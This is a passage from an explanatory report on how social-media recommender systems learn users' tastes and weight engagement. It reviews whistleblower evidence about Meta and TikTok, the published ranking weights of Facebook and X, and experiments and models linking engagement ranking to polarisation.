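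This happens because the algorithm corrects a low estimate of the risky option more slowly than a high one. If the risky option starts badly, its average drops below 0 and the algorithm switches to the safe option. It then tries the risky option only in its rare random picks, so the low estimate can last a long time. If the risky option starts well, the algorithm keeps choosing it, and the average soon falls back to its true value. In a simulation, the bias also lasted a long time when the risky option was slightly better than the safe one.

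Engineers can remove the bias against variable content by adding a bonus for rarely tried options, as upper confidence bound rules do. With two options and enough exploration, they can instead divide each result by the square root of the probability that the algorithm would pick that option, which gives extra weight to results from unlikely picks. Dividing by the probability itself overcorrects, and in the simulation it led the algorithm to favour the risky option.

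Haupt and Narayanan suggest that recommenders with this bias could suppress "noisier" content, which they expect to be less mainstream. Whether divisive posts count as noisy depends on how the system records reactions. If it records only likes, two posts with the same like rate also have the same variance, so the bias affects them equally. A bias against divisive posts can arise when reactions are graded, for example in a score that adds points for replies and subtracts them for reports.

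The bias also arises only if the system cannot explain the variation. A post that the left loves and the right hates gets very mixed results if the system treats all users alike, but fairly consistent results within each side if it accounts for their politics. The bias would therefore hold back divisive posts most when the platform has the least information about its users, which is also when testing them with such posts would be most useful.

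### Evidence about motives

In theory, a learning algorithm can favour provocative content or avoid it, so whether platforms use such content to learn tastes depends on what companies have done. A company might use provocative content to test users' tastes, tolerate it because it keeps people engaged, or show it as an unplanned by-product of a ranking formula. Deliberate testing should leave distinctive traces, such as code that rewards the system for learning about users, or records of the system showing partisan posts to users it knew little about when it expected another post to do better.

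The BBC published the fullest recent evidence in a March 2026 report accompanying its documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*. The report, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished, draws on more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders and on internal documents from Meta.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, worked on a team that had been reducing borderline content, the companies' term for posts that are harmful but legal, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. According to Tim, a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting such posts if users were engaging with them, because of competition from TikTok and its effect on the share price. Tim recalled people looking for another 2 or 3 percent of revenue in the next quarter. This is one person's anonymous account, but it is specific about who made the decision and why, and the reason was not to learn users' tastes.

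Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave a similar account of Reels, Instagram's short-video feature. Safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce new protections, and Motyl said those teams had an incentive to refuse "because toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic". Another former employee said that Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels while turning down requests for two child-safety specialists and ten people to work on elections.

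The internal documents that Motyl shared describe the promotion of provocative content as a by-product of how Meta's algorithms interpret engagement. According to one study, posts that touch on people's moral beliefs or incite violence draw disproportionate engagement, especially when they cause outrage. The algorithms then "presume that users like that content" and want more of it. In this case, engagement was a misleading signal of people's tastes. If nine in ten left-wing users applaud a post and nine in ten right-wing users denounce it, total engagement is the same for both groups and doesn't reveal the tastes of either. Recording likes and replies separately can help, but the system still has to analyse the text of a reply to detect whether it is angry.

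A company that wanted to know people's real tastes would have reason to correct this error. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could use satisfaction surveys and interface changes to find out whether engagement reflects what users value. Another internal document acknowledged that the financial incentives created by the algorithms did not seem to match Meta's mission, and warned that the company could not keep feeding users "fast-food" indefinitely. If a company knows about a by-product and leaves it in place, it is tolerating it.

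Motyl also ran experiments on how to rank feeds, sometimes on hundreds of millions of people, who often didn't know they were taking part. These experiments were a way of learning from users by comparing ways of ordering content. The BBC's report doesn't describe them as using provocative posts to find out what a particular person likes.

There is less evidence about TikTok. Ruofan Ding, who helped build its recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that engineers relied on safety teams to remove harmful posts and paid little attention to what posts were about: "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number." Ding noticed more borderline content as TikTok changed its algorithm almost every week to gain market share. He said this content appeared only after people had been browsing for a while. A platform using it to learn new users' tastes would have more reason to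 show it at the start, though Ding may have meant time spent in a single session rather than time since joining.

If engineers see only ID numbers, as Ding describes, they can't be picking provocative posts by hand. But a system trained to maximise engagement over many views could still show such posts as tests, without anyone intending or noticing it. It could learn by trial and error that a partisan post now leads to more likes later, as in the example.

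Both companies reject the BBC's account. Meta said any suggestion that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain is wrong, and pointed to its policies and its spending on safety. TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said it invests in technology to stop people from ever seeing harmful content. The whistleblowers hadn't alleged that the platforms use provocative posts to learn users' tastes, and neither company's response addresses this.

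Some summaries of the BBC's findings make stronger claims about motive than the BBC's report does. Bits of Freedom's *Do not prioritize profit over the health of TikTok and Instagram users* (2026) concludes that Meta and TikTok deliberately prioritise extreme content. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content* (2026) says that both companies deliberately weakened moderation. The page for the documentary, BBC Select's *Inside the Rage Machine*, calls outrage and division part of a business model, not a side effect. Tim's account gives some support for "deliberately" at Meta, but Ding's gives much less for it at TikTok. Even these stronger claims are about keeping users or making money, not about learning what users like.

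Lawsuits against Meta allege similar motives. In a complaint described in MediaPost's *States Sue Meta Over Social Media Addiction, Children's Privacy*, 33 American states allege that Meta's algorithms routinely show young users distressing content, which "induces them to spend increased time" on its platforms. The justice department of the US Virgin Islands later alleged that the algorithms direct harmful and inappropriate material to young users (USVI DOJ, 2025). These allegations were untested in court when the complaints were filed, and large parts of the states' complaint are blacked out. Still, lawyers trying to show bad intent had good reason to mention deliberate probing of users' tastes if they had found evidence of it.

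Published designs don't point to deliberate probing either. X's formula scores each post by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, with no term for what a reaction would reveal about the user. A high weight on replies could favour the partisan post, but only because people were likely to reply to it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified angry posts that users did not prefer, but that result doesn't show which weights were responsible. Google's published method for exploring short videos rewards uncertainty, but not disagreement among viewers. Both companies keep other parts of their systems private, so a separate step that tests users could exist.

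Tests from outside can establish what new users see, but provide little evidence of why. Reporters from the Swedish radio programme P3 Nyheter set up eight fake profiles modelled on typical young voters and analysed more than 10,000 posts on TikTok and Instagram. Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026) reports that Nazi and violent material appeared on TikTok within minutes, without any search for political content. Probing for users' tastes could produce this result, but so could showing new users whatever is popular with people their age. The reporters also found that young men saw much more political content than young women, so TikTok may have been acting on a guess about users' tastes more than trying to learn them.

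The available evidence therefore supports tolerance at Meta and a by-product at both companies better than it supports deliberate testing. It isn't conclusive, because whistleblowers choose which documents to share, and nobody has published either company's internal records of how its system explores. Those records could settle the matter if they included the predicted engagement for each post the system considered. If the system was probing, the records would show that it chose partisan posts despite lower predicted engagement, mostly for users it had little data on. If it chose those posts because their predicted engagement was high, no learning motive would be needed to explain them.

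### Divisive questions in Polis

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations that Taiwan has used in making policy, openly shows people statements to learn their views, which critics suspect feeds of doing covertly. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map of opinion and divides them into groups.

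Polis chooses the next statement for each participant by a weighted lottery. A statement gets a higher weight if votes on it do more to separate people on the map, a criterion loosely similar to the information measure in the example. The weight also rises with the share of voters who agree and falls with the share who pass. New statements get a temporary boost so that enough people vote on them.

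People using Polis know that they are answering questions, and they can see the groups formed from their answers. They can't reply to statements, so a divisive one can't start an argument in the replies. On social media, a reply that reveals a person's politics may also push the post up other people's feeds. A Polis vote mainly adds to the map of groups, which organisers use to look for statements with support in every group.

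## Ranking by predicted engagement and the spread of divisive posts

A platform can spread divisive posts without learning anything from them if its ranking formula gives enough weight to the reactions they draw. Leaks and published code have revealed some of the weights platforms have used, which vary enormously between reactions.

### Weights at Facebook and X

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The ranking now gave less weight to passive signals such as clicks and more to comments, shares and emoji reactions. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said news that people shared and talked about would get "some sort of tailwind", while news they only read would reach fewer people.

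The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing leaked documents, that Facebook's points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. A long insult under a post could therefore count as much as 30 likes.

The leaked papers also show how the change affected news, as Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio describe in *Ranking for engagement* (2026). Facebook wanted interaction between friends, so it multiplied reactions from people with looser ties by 0.3 to 0.5. For posts by newspapers and politicians, who aren't users' friends, the system therefore mainly predicted whether a user would reshare the post and how much the user's friends would then react. An article that starts an argument among friends does better on this measure than one that people read, like and forget.

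The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero in 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity did not fall.

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to release its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Messing reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the formula gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 27, and a reply that the author answered 75. One predicted reply therefore counted as much as 54 predicted likes. Twitter had already updated the published file by the time the Institute wrote about it.

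X released working weights again on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026). X has changed them several times since. The table gives the weights in early December 2026 according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
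|---|---|
| Click on the post | 0.274 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| New follow from the post | 4 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Reply between users who follow each other | 20 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

A reply between mutual followers counts as much as about 28 likes, so the formula still strongly favours posts that start conversations. The penalties are larger, though. If a post is 1 percentage point more likely to draw such a reply, its score rises by 0.2, but that gain is cancelled if the viewer is also 0.36 percentage points more likely to press "not interested".

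X calculates these probabilities separately for each viewer, which limits what the penalties can do about divisive posts. A post mocking one party will annoy that party's supporters, and the formula should keep it away from them. The other party's supporters are unlikely to mute or report it, so it may well score highly for them. The penalties therefore probably do more to spare people from attacks on their own side than to reduce attacks in general.

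X has also written code that targets provocation more directly. Mick describes a label for posts that fish for replies, which stops predicted replies from counting towards their score. The public code is missing a switch, so outsiders can't confirm that this rule is active. X has built another rule, but not turned it on, that would cut the scores of some posts by strangers by 70 percent. It would apply to posts that show what X calls "negativity", meaning more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual.

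Publishing weights also lets people who post learn which reactions to provoke. Within days of the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on Business Insider's advice on how to work within the system. The Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that people may game published formulas but doesn't consider this a decisive argument against transparency, since platforms can detect gaming and adjust.

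### Zuckerberg's claim about borderline content

High weights on comments and shares help divisive posts only if those posts draw more comments and shares. Mark Zuckerberg said in a November 2018 note that this was the general pattern on Facebook. He wrote that people engage with a post more, on average, as it gets closer to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

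Zuckerberg added that the pattern holds wherever the company sets the limit. If so, stricter rules can't remove the problem, because engagement would peak just below the new limit. He proposed showing posts to fewer people as they approach the limit, which would remove the reward for getting close to it. Insiders say that Meta later loosened its restrictions on such posts to compete with TikTok.

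The note illustrated the claim with a curve but gave no data. The claim is still significant, because the head of a company that made its money from engagement had little reason to invent it. However, it is about borderline content in general, including nudity and gore, and posts can divide people politically without coming close to the limit of what is allowed.

### How reaction weights can lift extreme posts

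Germano and colleagues built a model in which a ranking formula favours extreme political content without taking account of what the content says. This result requires only a difference in how often people react, without borderline posts or any intent to provoke.

Users and news items each have a position on a line, for example from left to right. Both are most common near the middle. A user can tell from a headline which side an item is on, but has to click to find out how extreme it is.

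Users arrive one at a time and each clicks on one item. More than half of users prefer items from their own side, and all users are more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

After clicking, the user may react, for example with a like or a share. Only "active" users ever do this, and only if the item is within half a standard deviation of their own position. The chance that a user is active rises with distance from the middle. In the simplest version of the formula it is:

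chance of being active = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

Here z is the user's distance from the middle in standard deviations. The chance is zero for a user exactly in the middle, 39 percent at a distance of 1, and 86 percent at a distance of 2.

The platform then updates the item's popularity and ranks all items by it for the next user:

popularity gained = 1 for a click, or 1 + η for a click with a reaction

The platform chooses the weight η (eta). If it is zero, only clicks count. Before the ranking starts to influence anyone, an item gains an average of 1 + η × μ in popularity per click, where μ is the share of its readers who react.

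The table shows the effect of this when η = 100 and users and items are equally spread out. It leaves out the preference for one's own side, which would strengthen the effect. The second column uses the formula above. In the third column, every user has the same 29 percent chance of being active, which is the average in the second.

| Item's distance from the middle, in standard deviations | Popularity per click if extreme users react more | Popularity per click if everyone is equally likely to react |
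|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

When extreme users react more, an item one standard deviation from the middle gains nearly four times as much popularity per click as an item in the middle. It rises in the list, so moderate users see it first and some click on it, which raises it further. Items three standard deviations from the middle gain little, because hardly anyone holds views close enough to endorse them. In the model, ranking therefore promotes clearly partisan items on each side more than fringe items.

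When all users are equally likely to react, giving weight to reactions favours the middle, where most users are. Germano and colleagues prove that raising this weight, η, then reduces polarisation. The argument against weighting reactions therefore depends on extreme users being more likely to react.

They measure polarisation as the average distance between what left-wing and right-wing users click on, so it describes what users consume rather than what they believe. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. The average distance between the clicked items and the truth, which they call misinformation, rose from 2.4 to 3.6. This second result depends on the assumption that the truth lies close to the dividing line between the two sides, and they acknowledge that it may not hold if the truth is far from that line.

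A weight of 100 is also high for likes, the most common reaction, since a like on X counts as about 2.6 clicks. With η at 2.6, the first three figures in the middle column become 1.04, 1.22 and 1.13, so partisan items have a much smaller advantage. Copying a link or replying to a mutual follower counts as about 73 clicks, so the model's mechanism would work mainly through these rarer reactions.

In the model, the platform can also personalise by keeping a separate ranking for each side and discounting the other side's clicks and reactions, from not at all to completely. More personalisation increases engagement and the distance between what the two sides read. It barely changes misinformation, because each side mostly swaps articles from the other side for equally extreme ones from its own.

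There is good evidence for the assumption about extreme users, at least for politics. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study of over 10 million American Facebook users by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues, which found that shares of political and other serious news clustered towards the two ends of the political spectrum, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. This difference makes it unlikely that the clusters simply reflect a shortage of moderates on Facebook. Germano and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Luca Braghieri and colleagues, which found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to get at least 100 shares.

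Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each reaction, arguing that a higher tax would lead a platform to choose a lower η. But each user in their model clicks on exactly one item, so total clicks never change, and the platform's payoff is a constant plus (1 − tax) × number of reactions. The platform would therefore keep the same η under any tax below 1, the value of a reaction to the platform, and give reactions no weight under any tax above 1. η would fall gradually only if the model included something it leaves out, such as users who click less when the feed bores them. A general tax would also penalise likes on sports and recipe posts, where reactions appear to do no harm in the model. Germano and colleagues suggest charging different rates by subject, but somebody would then have to decide which posts are political.

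### Surveys around the 2018 change

In 2018 Facebook gave reactions more weight in its ranking formula, so under the model, polarisation should have increased afterwards. Germano and colleagues looked for this increase in surveys of people's opinions, which the formula would affect less directly than clicks.

The Italian data come from 26,558 interviews that the polling company Ipsos conducted between June 2017 and June 2018. The researchers compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after the change. They counted anyone who chose "left", "right" or a more extreme label as non-moderate, and anyone who chose the centre, centre-left or centre-right as moderate. About 36 percent of respondents were non-moderate before the change.

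After the change in January 2018, the share of non-moderates rose by 4.6 percentage points more among internet users than among others, with a standard error of 1.7 points. This estimate controls for differences between municipalities, respondents' characteristics, and anything that affected everyone in a region at the same time. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, and a significant gap appeared only in the third month after it.

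The survey's timing is awkward because Italy held a general election on 4 March 2018. A heated campaign could easily have affected people who followed politics online more than those who followed it on television, and the statistical controls wouldn't remove that difference. People with strong views might also have turned to the internet for political news during the campaign, which would raise the share of non-moderates among internet users even if nobody changed their mind. The survey also had no question about Facebook, so the researchers used the internet as a proxy, because Facebook was by far the largest social network in Italy.

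American survey data allowed a more direct comparison between Facebook users and non-users. After the change, Facebook users became more likely to report extreme positions, and their affective polarisation rose more than that of non-users. Because similar results appeared in both countries, the Italian election is less likely to be the full explanation. But people choose whether to use Facebook, and the 2018 change also made feeds more personalised, so neither survey can isolate the effect of the reaction weights.

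### Experiments with a changing news list

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, a Barcelona group that includes Germano and Gómez tested the model on people. In the first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 Americans stated their positions on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum, in random order. They clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

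The results supported all three of the model's assumptions about behaviour. Each step up the list made an article about 1.09 times as likely to get a click, so the top article had about twice the chance of the bottom one. Participants at the extremes clicked on articles that matched their own position about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and those in the centre did so about twice as often. After clicking, about 50 percent of participants on the far left and 47 percent on the far right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 percent of everyone else.

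This last difference exists, but it is much smaller than in the original model, where people in the exact middle never react. If centrists react 30 to 40 percent of the time, they can do a lot to keep centrist articles near the top. The model therefore seems to predict the right direction of the effect but overstate its size.

In the second experiment, each of 1,534 participants used lists that earlier participants' choices had reordered. Some lists were ranked by clicks alone and were the same for everybody. Others gave a like or share 100 times the weight of a click, and counted only the choices of people in the participant's own group (left, centre or right). The researchers ran 24 separate sequences of rankings, each with about 250 participants. The table shows the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list.

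| Outlet | Clicks only, same list for all | Personalised list for the left | Personalised list for the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Far right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

With clicks only, centrist articles did best by a wide margin. In the right's personalised list, moderate-right and far-right articles both overtook centrist ones, and far-right articles came top. In the left's list, only moderate-left articles overtook centrist ones, and far-left articles came just behind the centre.

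Participants' clicks changed less than the rankings did. Among participants on both the left and the right, clicks on extreme articles from their own side rose by about 20 percent, and clicks on centrist articles fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent. Participants in the centre showed no significant change.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it would normally be with this many participants, because people who used the same list influenced one another's clicks. For each topic, there were only three independent lists of each kind, too few for a significant result when each list counts as one observation. The researchers also grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 and got the same pattern of significant results. Clicks shifted towards more extreme articles on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change, and the two sides moved apart on every topic except gender.

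The experiment changed the reaction weight and the personalisation together, so it can't show which mattered more. The researchers used simulations based on the first experiment to estimate their separate effects. Personalisation alone drove the two sides' clicks further apart than the reaction weight alone did, and it increased clicks on extreme articles at least as much. If the simulations are right, lowering the weight on likes and shares while keeping feeds personalised would leave much of the effect in place.

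Participants also reacted to political news stories that the researchers had chosen, and they only said which stories they would like or share. On a real platform, other people can see a user's likes, and most posts have nothing to do with politics.

### Twitter's ranking and a chronological feed

Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sessions in total.

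| Share of political tweets that | Twitter's algorithm | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62 percent | 52 percent |
| were hostile to the other political side | 46 percent | 38 percent |
| came from the reader's own side | 50 percent | 48 percent |
| came from the opposing side | 16 percent | 11 percent |

The algorithm clearly favoured angry and hostile tweets. But 38 percent of the political tweets in the chronological feed were also hostile, so most of the hostility users saw came from the accounts they followed and would have appeared without ranking.

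The algorithm also showed people more tweets from the other side, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. The researchers note that a 2023 experiment on Facebook by Andrew Guess and colleagues also found more content from both sides, but with a larger increase from the user's own. But readers said the tweets the algorithm picked made them feel worse about the other side than the chronological ones did. These were reactions to single tweets, and the researchers do not treat them as lasting changes in attitude.

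Users didn't especially want this material. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological timeline's political tweets. The algorithm seems to have been reasonably good at choosing tweets about other subjects, but worse than chronological order at choosing political ones.

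Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about the weights from these results. Twitter's algorithm could recommend tweets by strangers, whereas the chronological feed showed only tweets from accounts the user followed, so the comparison mixes the effect of ranking with the effect of a larger pool of tweets. About 78 percent of the participants leaned Democratic, a higher share than among Twitter users in general.

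X's feed has changed a great deal since then, but a mismatch with what users say they value remains. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, labelled the basic human values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users and examined which posts the ranking amplified. They trace the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself, which suggests that predicting engagement more accurately won't be enough to fix it.

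### Ranking by what users say they want

As an alternative to ranking by predicted engagement, Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They had asked users whether, when using Twitter, they wanted to be shown tweets like each one they rated. They scored each yes as 1, each "indifferent" as 0 and each no as −1. They then built each user's feed from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets that user had rated.

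Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between the two sides. Readers also felt happier and less angry.

Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed built this way would feel more pleasant but give readers a more one-sided view, so the researchers warn that it might reinforce echo chambers.

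The young Americans Kim and colleagues interviewed didn't shut out the other side in this way, but they were building feeds for fictional people and had time to think about principles. The Twitter users judged tweets one by one for themselves, which is closer to how a platform would collect such answers. When people rate single posts, nobody asks them whether the whole feed has become one-sided.

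The simulation was exploratory and could only reorder a fixed set of tweets. A platform that ranked by stated preference would search millions of posts for ones users would approve of, and authors would start to write for approval. These effects could make the feed either calmer or more one-sided than the simulated one.

The result also complicates the case against engagement ranking, because a formula that reduces hostile posts can make feeds more one-sided, or vice versa. A platform that wanted to reduce both problems would have to measure both, for example by checking what a post says about the other side as well as whether the reader likes it.

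### Toxic posts and profit

Aarushi Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* studies a more drastic change. In an experiment in India with millions of users of a video platform similar to TikTok, some users got randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. They saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts, mostly because the users who were most interested in such posts spent less time on the platform. When these users did come across a toxic post, they were more likely than before to engage with it.

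Random feeds therefore did little to reduce these users' appetite for toxic posts. Survey answers suggested that some of them moved to other platforms, so the total amount of toxic material they saw may have fallen by less than 27 percent. The experiment also removed all personalisation, including recommendations of music and jokes that people liked, so it provides little evidence about milder changes such as lowering one weight.

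George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly selected users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, without changing how the platforms ranked posts. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. This suggests that a platform that hid toxic posts would lose some revenue, at least for the first few weeks. The researchers couldn't test whether a less toxic platform would attract people who currently stay away, because everyone else's feed stayed the same.

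In a 2024 theoretical paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show when a company has a reason to promote harmful posts. A platform funded by advertising earns more when users spend more time on it. If harmful posts keep people on the platform longer, showing more of them can be profitable even though users end up worse off.

The incentive to promote divisive posts is weaker for a business that needs people to pay for its product. Yan and Miller (2026) found that polarising news increased the time readers spent on a site but not subscriptions. Facebook's experience also suggests that reducing divisive content can cost a business little, since activity did not fall when the company removed the angry emoji's weight in its ranking. The cost probably depends on the method, because hiding a post removes something people would have looked at, while changing a weight replaces it with the next post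 in the queue.

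## How feedback between users and recommendations can form clusters

A recommender learns from users' reactions to posts it chose, so over many sessions a small difference between two users can grow into two very different feeds. This can happen because the system's estimate of each user's tastes narrows while the tastes stay the same, or because the tastes themselves move towards what the feed contains. Either process can produce content clusters, but only the second changes what people want or believe.

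### A feed that narrows while tastes stay fixed

Suppose a feed starts with equal shares of sport and politics. One user always clicks on 60 percent of the sport posts and 50 percent of the political ones. After each round, the platform gives each topic a share of the feed in proportion to the clicks it drew:

new share of sport = 0.6 × share of sport / (0.6 × share of sport + 0.5 × share of politics)

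In the first round, sport draws 0.30 clicks per post in the feed and politics 0.25, so sport's share of the feed rises to 0.30 / 0.55, or 55 percent. The odds of sport against politics grow by a factor of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 in every round, reaching 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 to 1 after ten rounds. The last column of the table shows a second user, whose two click rates are swapped.

| Rounds | Sport in the first user's feed | First user's clicks per 100 posts | Sport in the second user's feed |
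|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 55.0 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 71 percent | 57.1 | 29 percent |
| 10 | 86 percent | 58.6 | 14 percent |
| 20 | 97 percent | 59.7 | 3 percent |

The feeds end up almost entirely separate, although each user would still click on half the posts they no longer see. The platform gains fewer than five clicks per 100 posts from separating the feeds.

The feed narrows because the platform doesn't adjust clicks for how often it showed each topic. Sport gets more clicks partly because the user likes it more and partly because the feed already contains more of it. If the platform divided clicks by showings and set each topic's share in proportion to the resulting rate, sport would settle at 0.6 / 1.1, or 55 percent of the feed. Accurate estimates don't guarantee a varied feed, though, because a platform that always showed the topic with the higher rate would immediately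 show only sport.

Exploration limits the narrowing. If the platform picked a fifth of the posts at random and updated the rest as before, the share of sport would be 79 percent after ten rounds and could never pass 90 percent. The platform would lose less than one click per 100 posts.

### Opinions that move towards the feed

Now suppose that people's opinions respond to what they see. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use control theory, the engineering field that studies systems which react to their own output. Their simplest model puts each user's opinion between 0 and 1 and moves it a little towards each post:

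new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × position of the post

The recommender shows posts at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and posts at 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten posts. Without intervention, they eventually approach 1 and 0.

De Pasquale and colleagues then replace some of the matching posts with random posts from anywhere on the scale. In their simulations, adding more random posts reduced both polarisation and engagement. But a modest share of them has a limited effect. If a fifth of the posts are random, the average post shown to a user above the midpoint is at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the user's opinion settles at roughly 0.9.

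Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, had already studied a richer version, in which the recommender has to discover what the user likes. A news aggregator shows one user a series of articles, each either for (+1) or against (−1) some policy. The user's opinion lies between −1 and 1 and follows this rule:

new opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article's position

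The three weights add up to 1. The user prefers to click on articles they agree with:

chance of a click = ½ + ½ × opinion × article's position

The aggregator chooses articles with the epsilon-greedy bandit rule. Rossi and colleagues found that it nearly always settles on one side. The user's long-run opinion then differs from what it would be under purely random recommendations by:

distortion = γ / (α + γ) × (1 − share of articles picked at random)

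The table works this out for a user who starts at 0.30, mildly in favour, with α and γ both 0.15.

| Articles picked at random | Long-run opinion if the aggregator settles on articles in favour | Click rate in that case | Long-run opinion if it settles on articles against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.60 | 77 percent | −0.30 |
| 50 percent | 0.40 | 60 percent | −0.10 |
| 100 percent | 0.15 | 50 percent | 0.15 |

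With little randomness, a few chance clicks early on can determine which side of the issue a user ends up on. A user with no initial opinion is equally likely to go either way, so a population that starts neutral would split into one group near 0.45 and another near −0.45.

Showing some articles at random reduces the distortion, but it also reduces the aggregator's clicks. For a neutral user, the extra clicks from personalisation are proportional to the square of the personalised share of the feed. Making 10 percent of the articles random therefore cuts the distortion by 10 percent and the extra clicks by 19 percent.

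The user in this model absorbs every headline, whether or not they click on it. Rossi and colleagues chose this so that any bias in the user's opinion must come from biased recommendations. But the aggregator has only extreme articles to offer, and the user has no friends or other source of news. The size of the distortion also depends on γ and α, which nobody has measured for a real feed. At 10 percent randomness, the distortion is 0.45 if new articles matter as much as the initial opinion, but would be 0.15 if they mattered a fifth as much.

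### A proof and a live test at Facebook

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Facebook, asked when a user and a recommender would ever stop changing each other. Their recommender predicts the chance of a like from the inner product, or score, of the user's and the item's vectors. They assume that seeing an item strengthens whatever inclination the user already has:

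chance of a like = predicted chance + γ × room left × 2.33 × score × e^(−score²)

Here γ is the user's sensitivity, and "room left" is the distance from the predicted chance to 1 if the score is positive, or to 0 if it is negative. With γ = 0.2 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62 percent chance of a like, but the true chance is 69 percent. Because the user likes the item more often than predicted, the system raises the score, and the user then again likes the item slightly more often than predicted. At a score of 2, the predicted and true chances are both about 88 percent, because the user already has a firm view.

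Kalimeris and colleagues prove that a user's preferences stop changing only if the user has none, and that even this state is unstable. As long as the items vary in every dimension the system tracks, any slight preference keeps growing. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows quite directly from the assumption that users are always a little keener than the system predicts. The proof also doesn't show how fast preferences grow. Growth slows as views get firmer, so it could become too slow to matter, and the researchers list the rate as an open question.

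In simulations with both artificial items and real film and song ratings, the chance that a user would like an item moved towards 1 if the user initially leaned towards it and towards 0 otherwise. Recommendations concentrated on the items closest to the user's initial tastes, and did so faster when the recommender was less random. Updating the user's vector more cautiously also kept the feed more varied.

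The live experiment was narrower. Mildly sexual videos that broke no rules had made up more than 25 percent of what Facebook's video recommender showed some users in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, the researchers multiplied the recommender's scores for such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. These users saw progressively fewer of the videos than a control group of the same size, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent.

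*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, mentions two possible problems. The system may read too much into some interactions, or the user's preferences may really have drifted. The experiment didn't measure tastes, so it can't distinguish between the two. If anything, the rise in engagement fits a misreading better, because users who had really come to want these videos should have interacted less, at least at first, when the videos became scarce. The experiment also demoted one type of content instead of adding random posts, and it didn't involve politics.

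### Recommendations that keep tastes stable

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, asked whether a recommender could serve people without changing them. In their model, a user's taste and each item are arrows of length 1, and what matters is the angle between them. After each item, the taste moves:

new taste = old taste + η × (old taste · item) × item, rescaled to length 1

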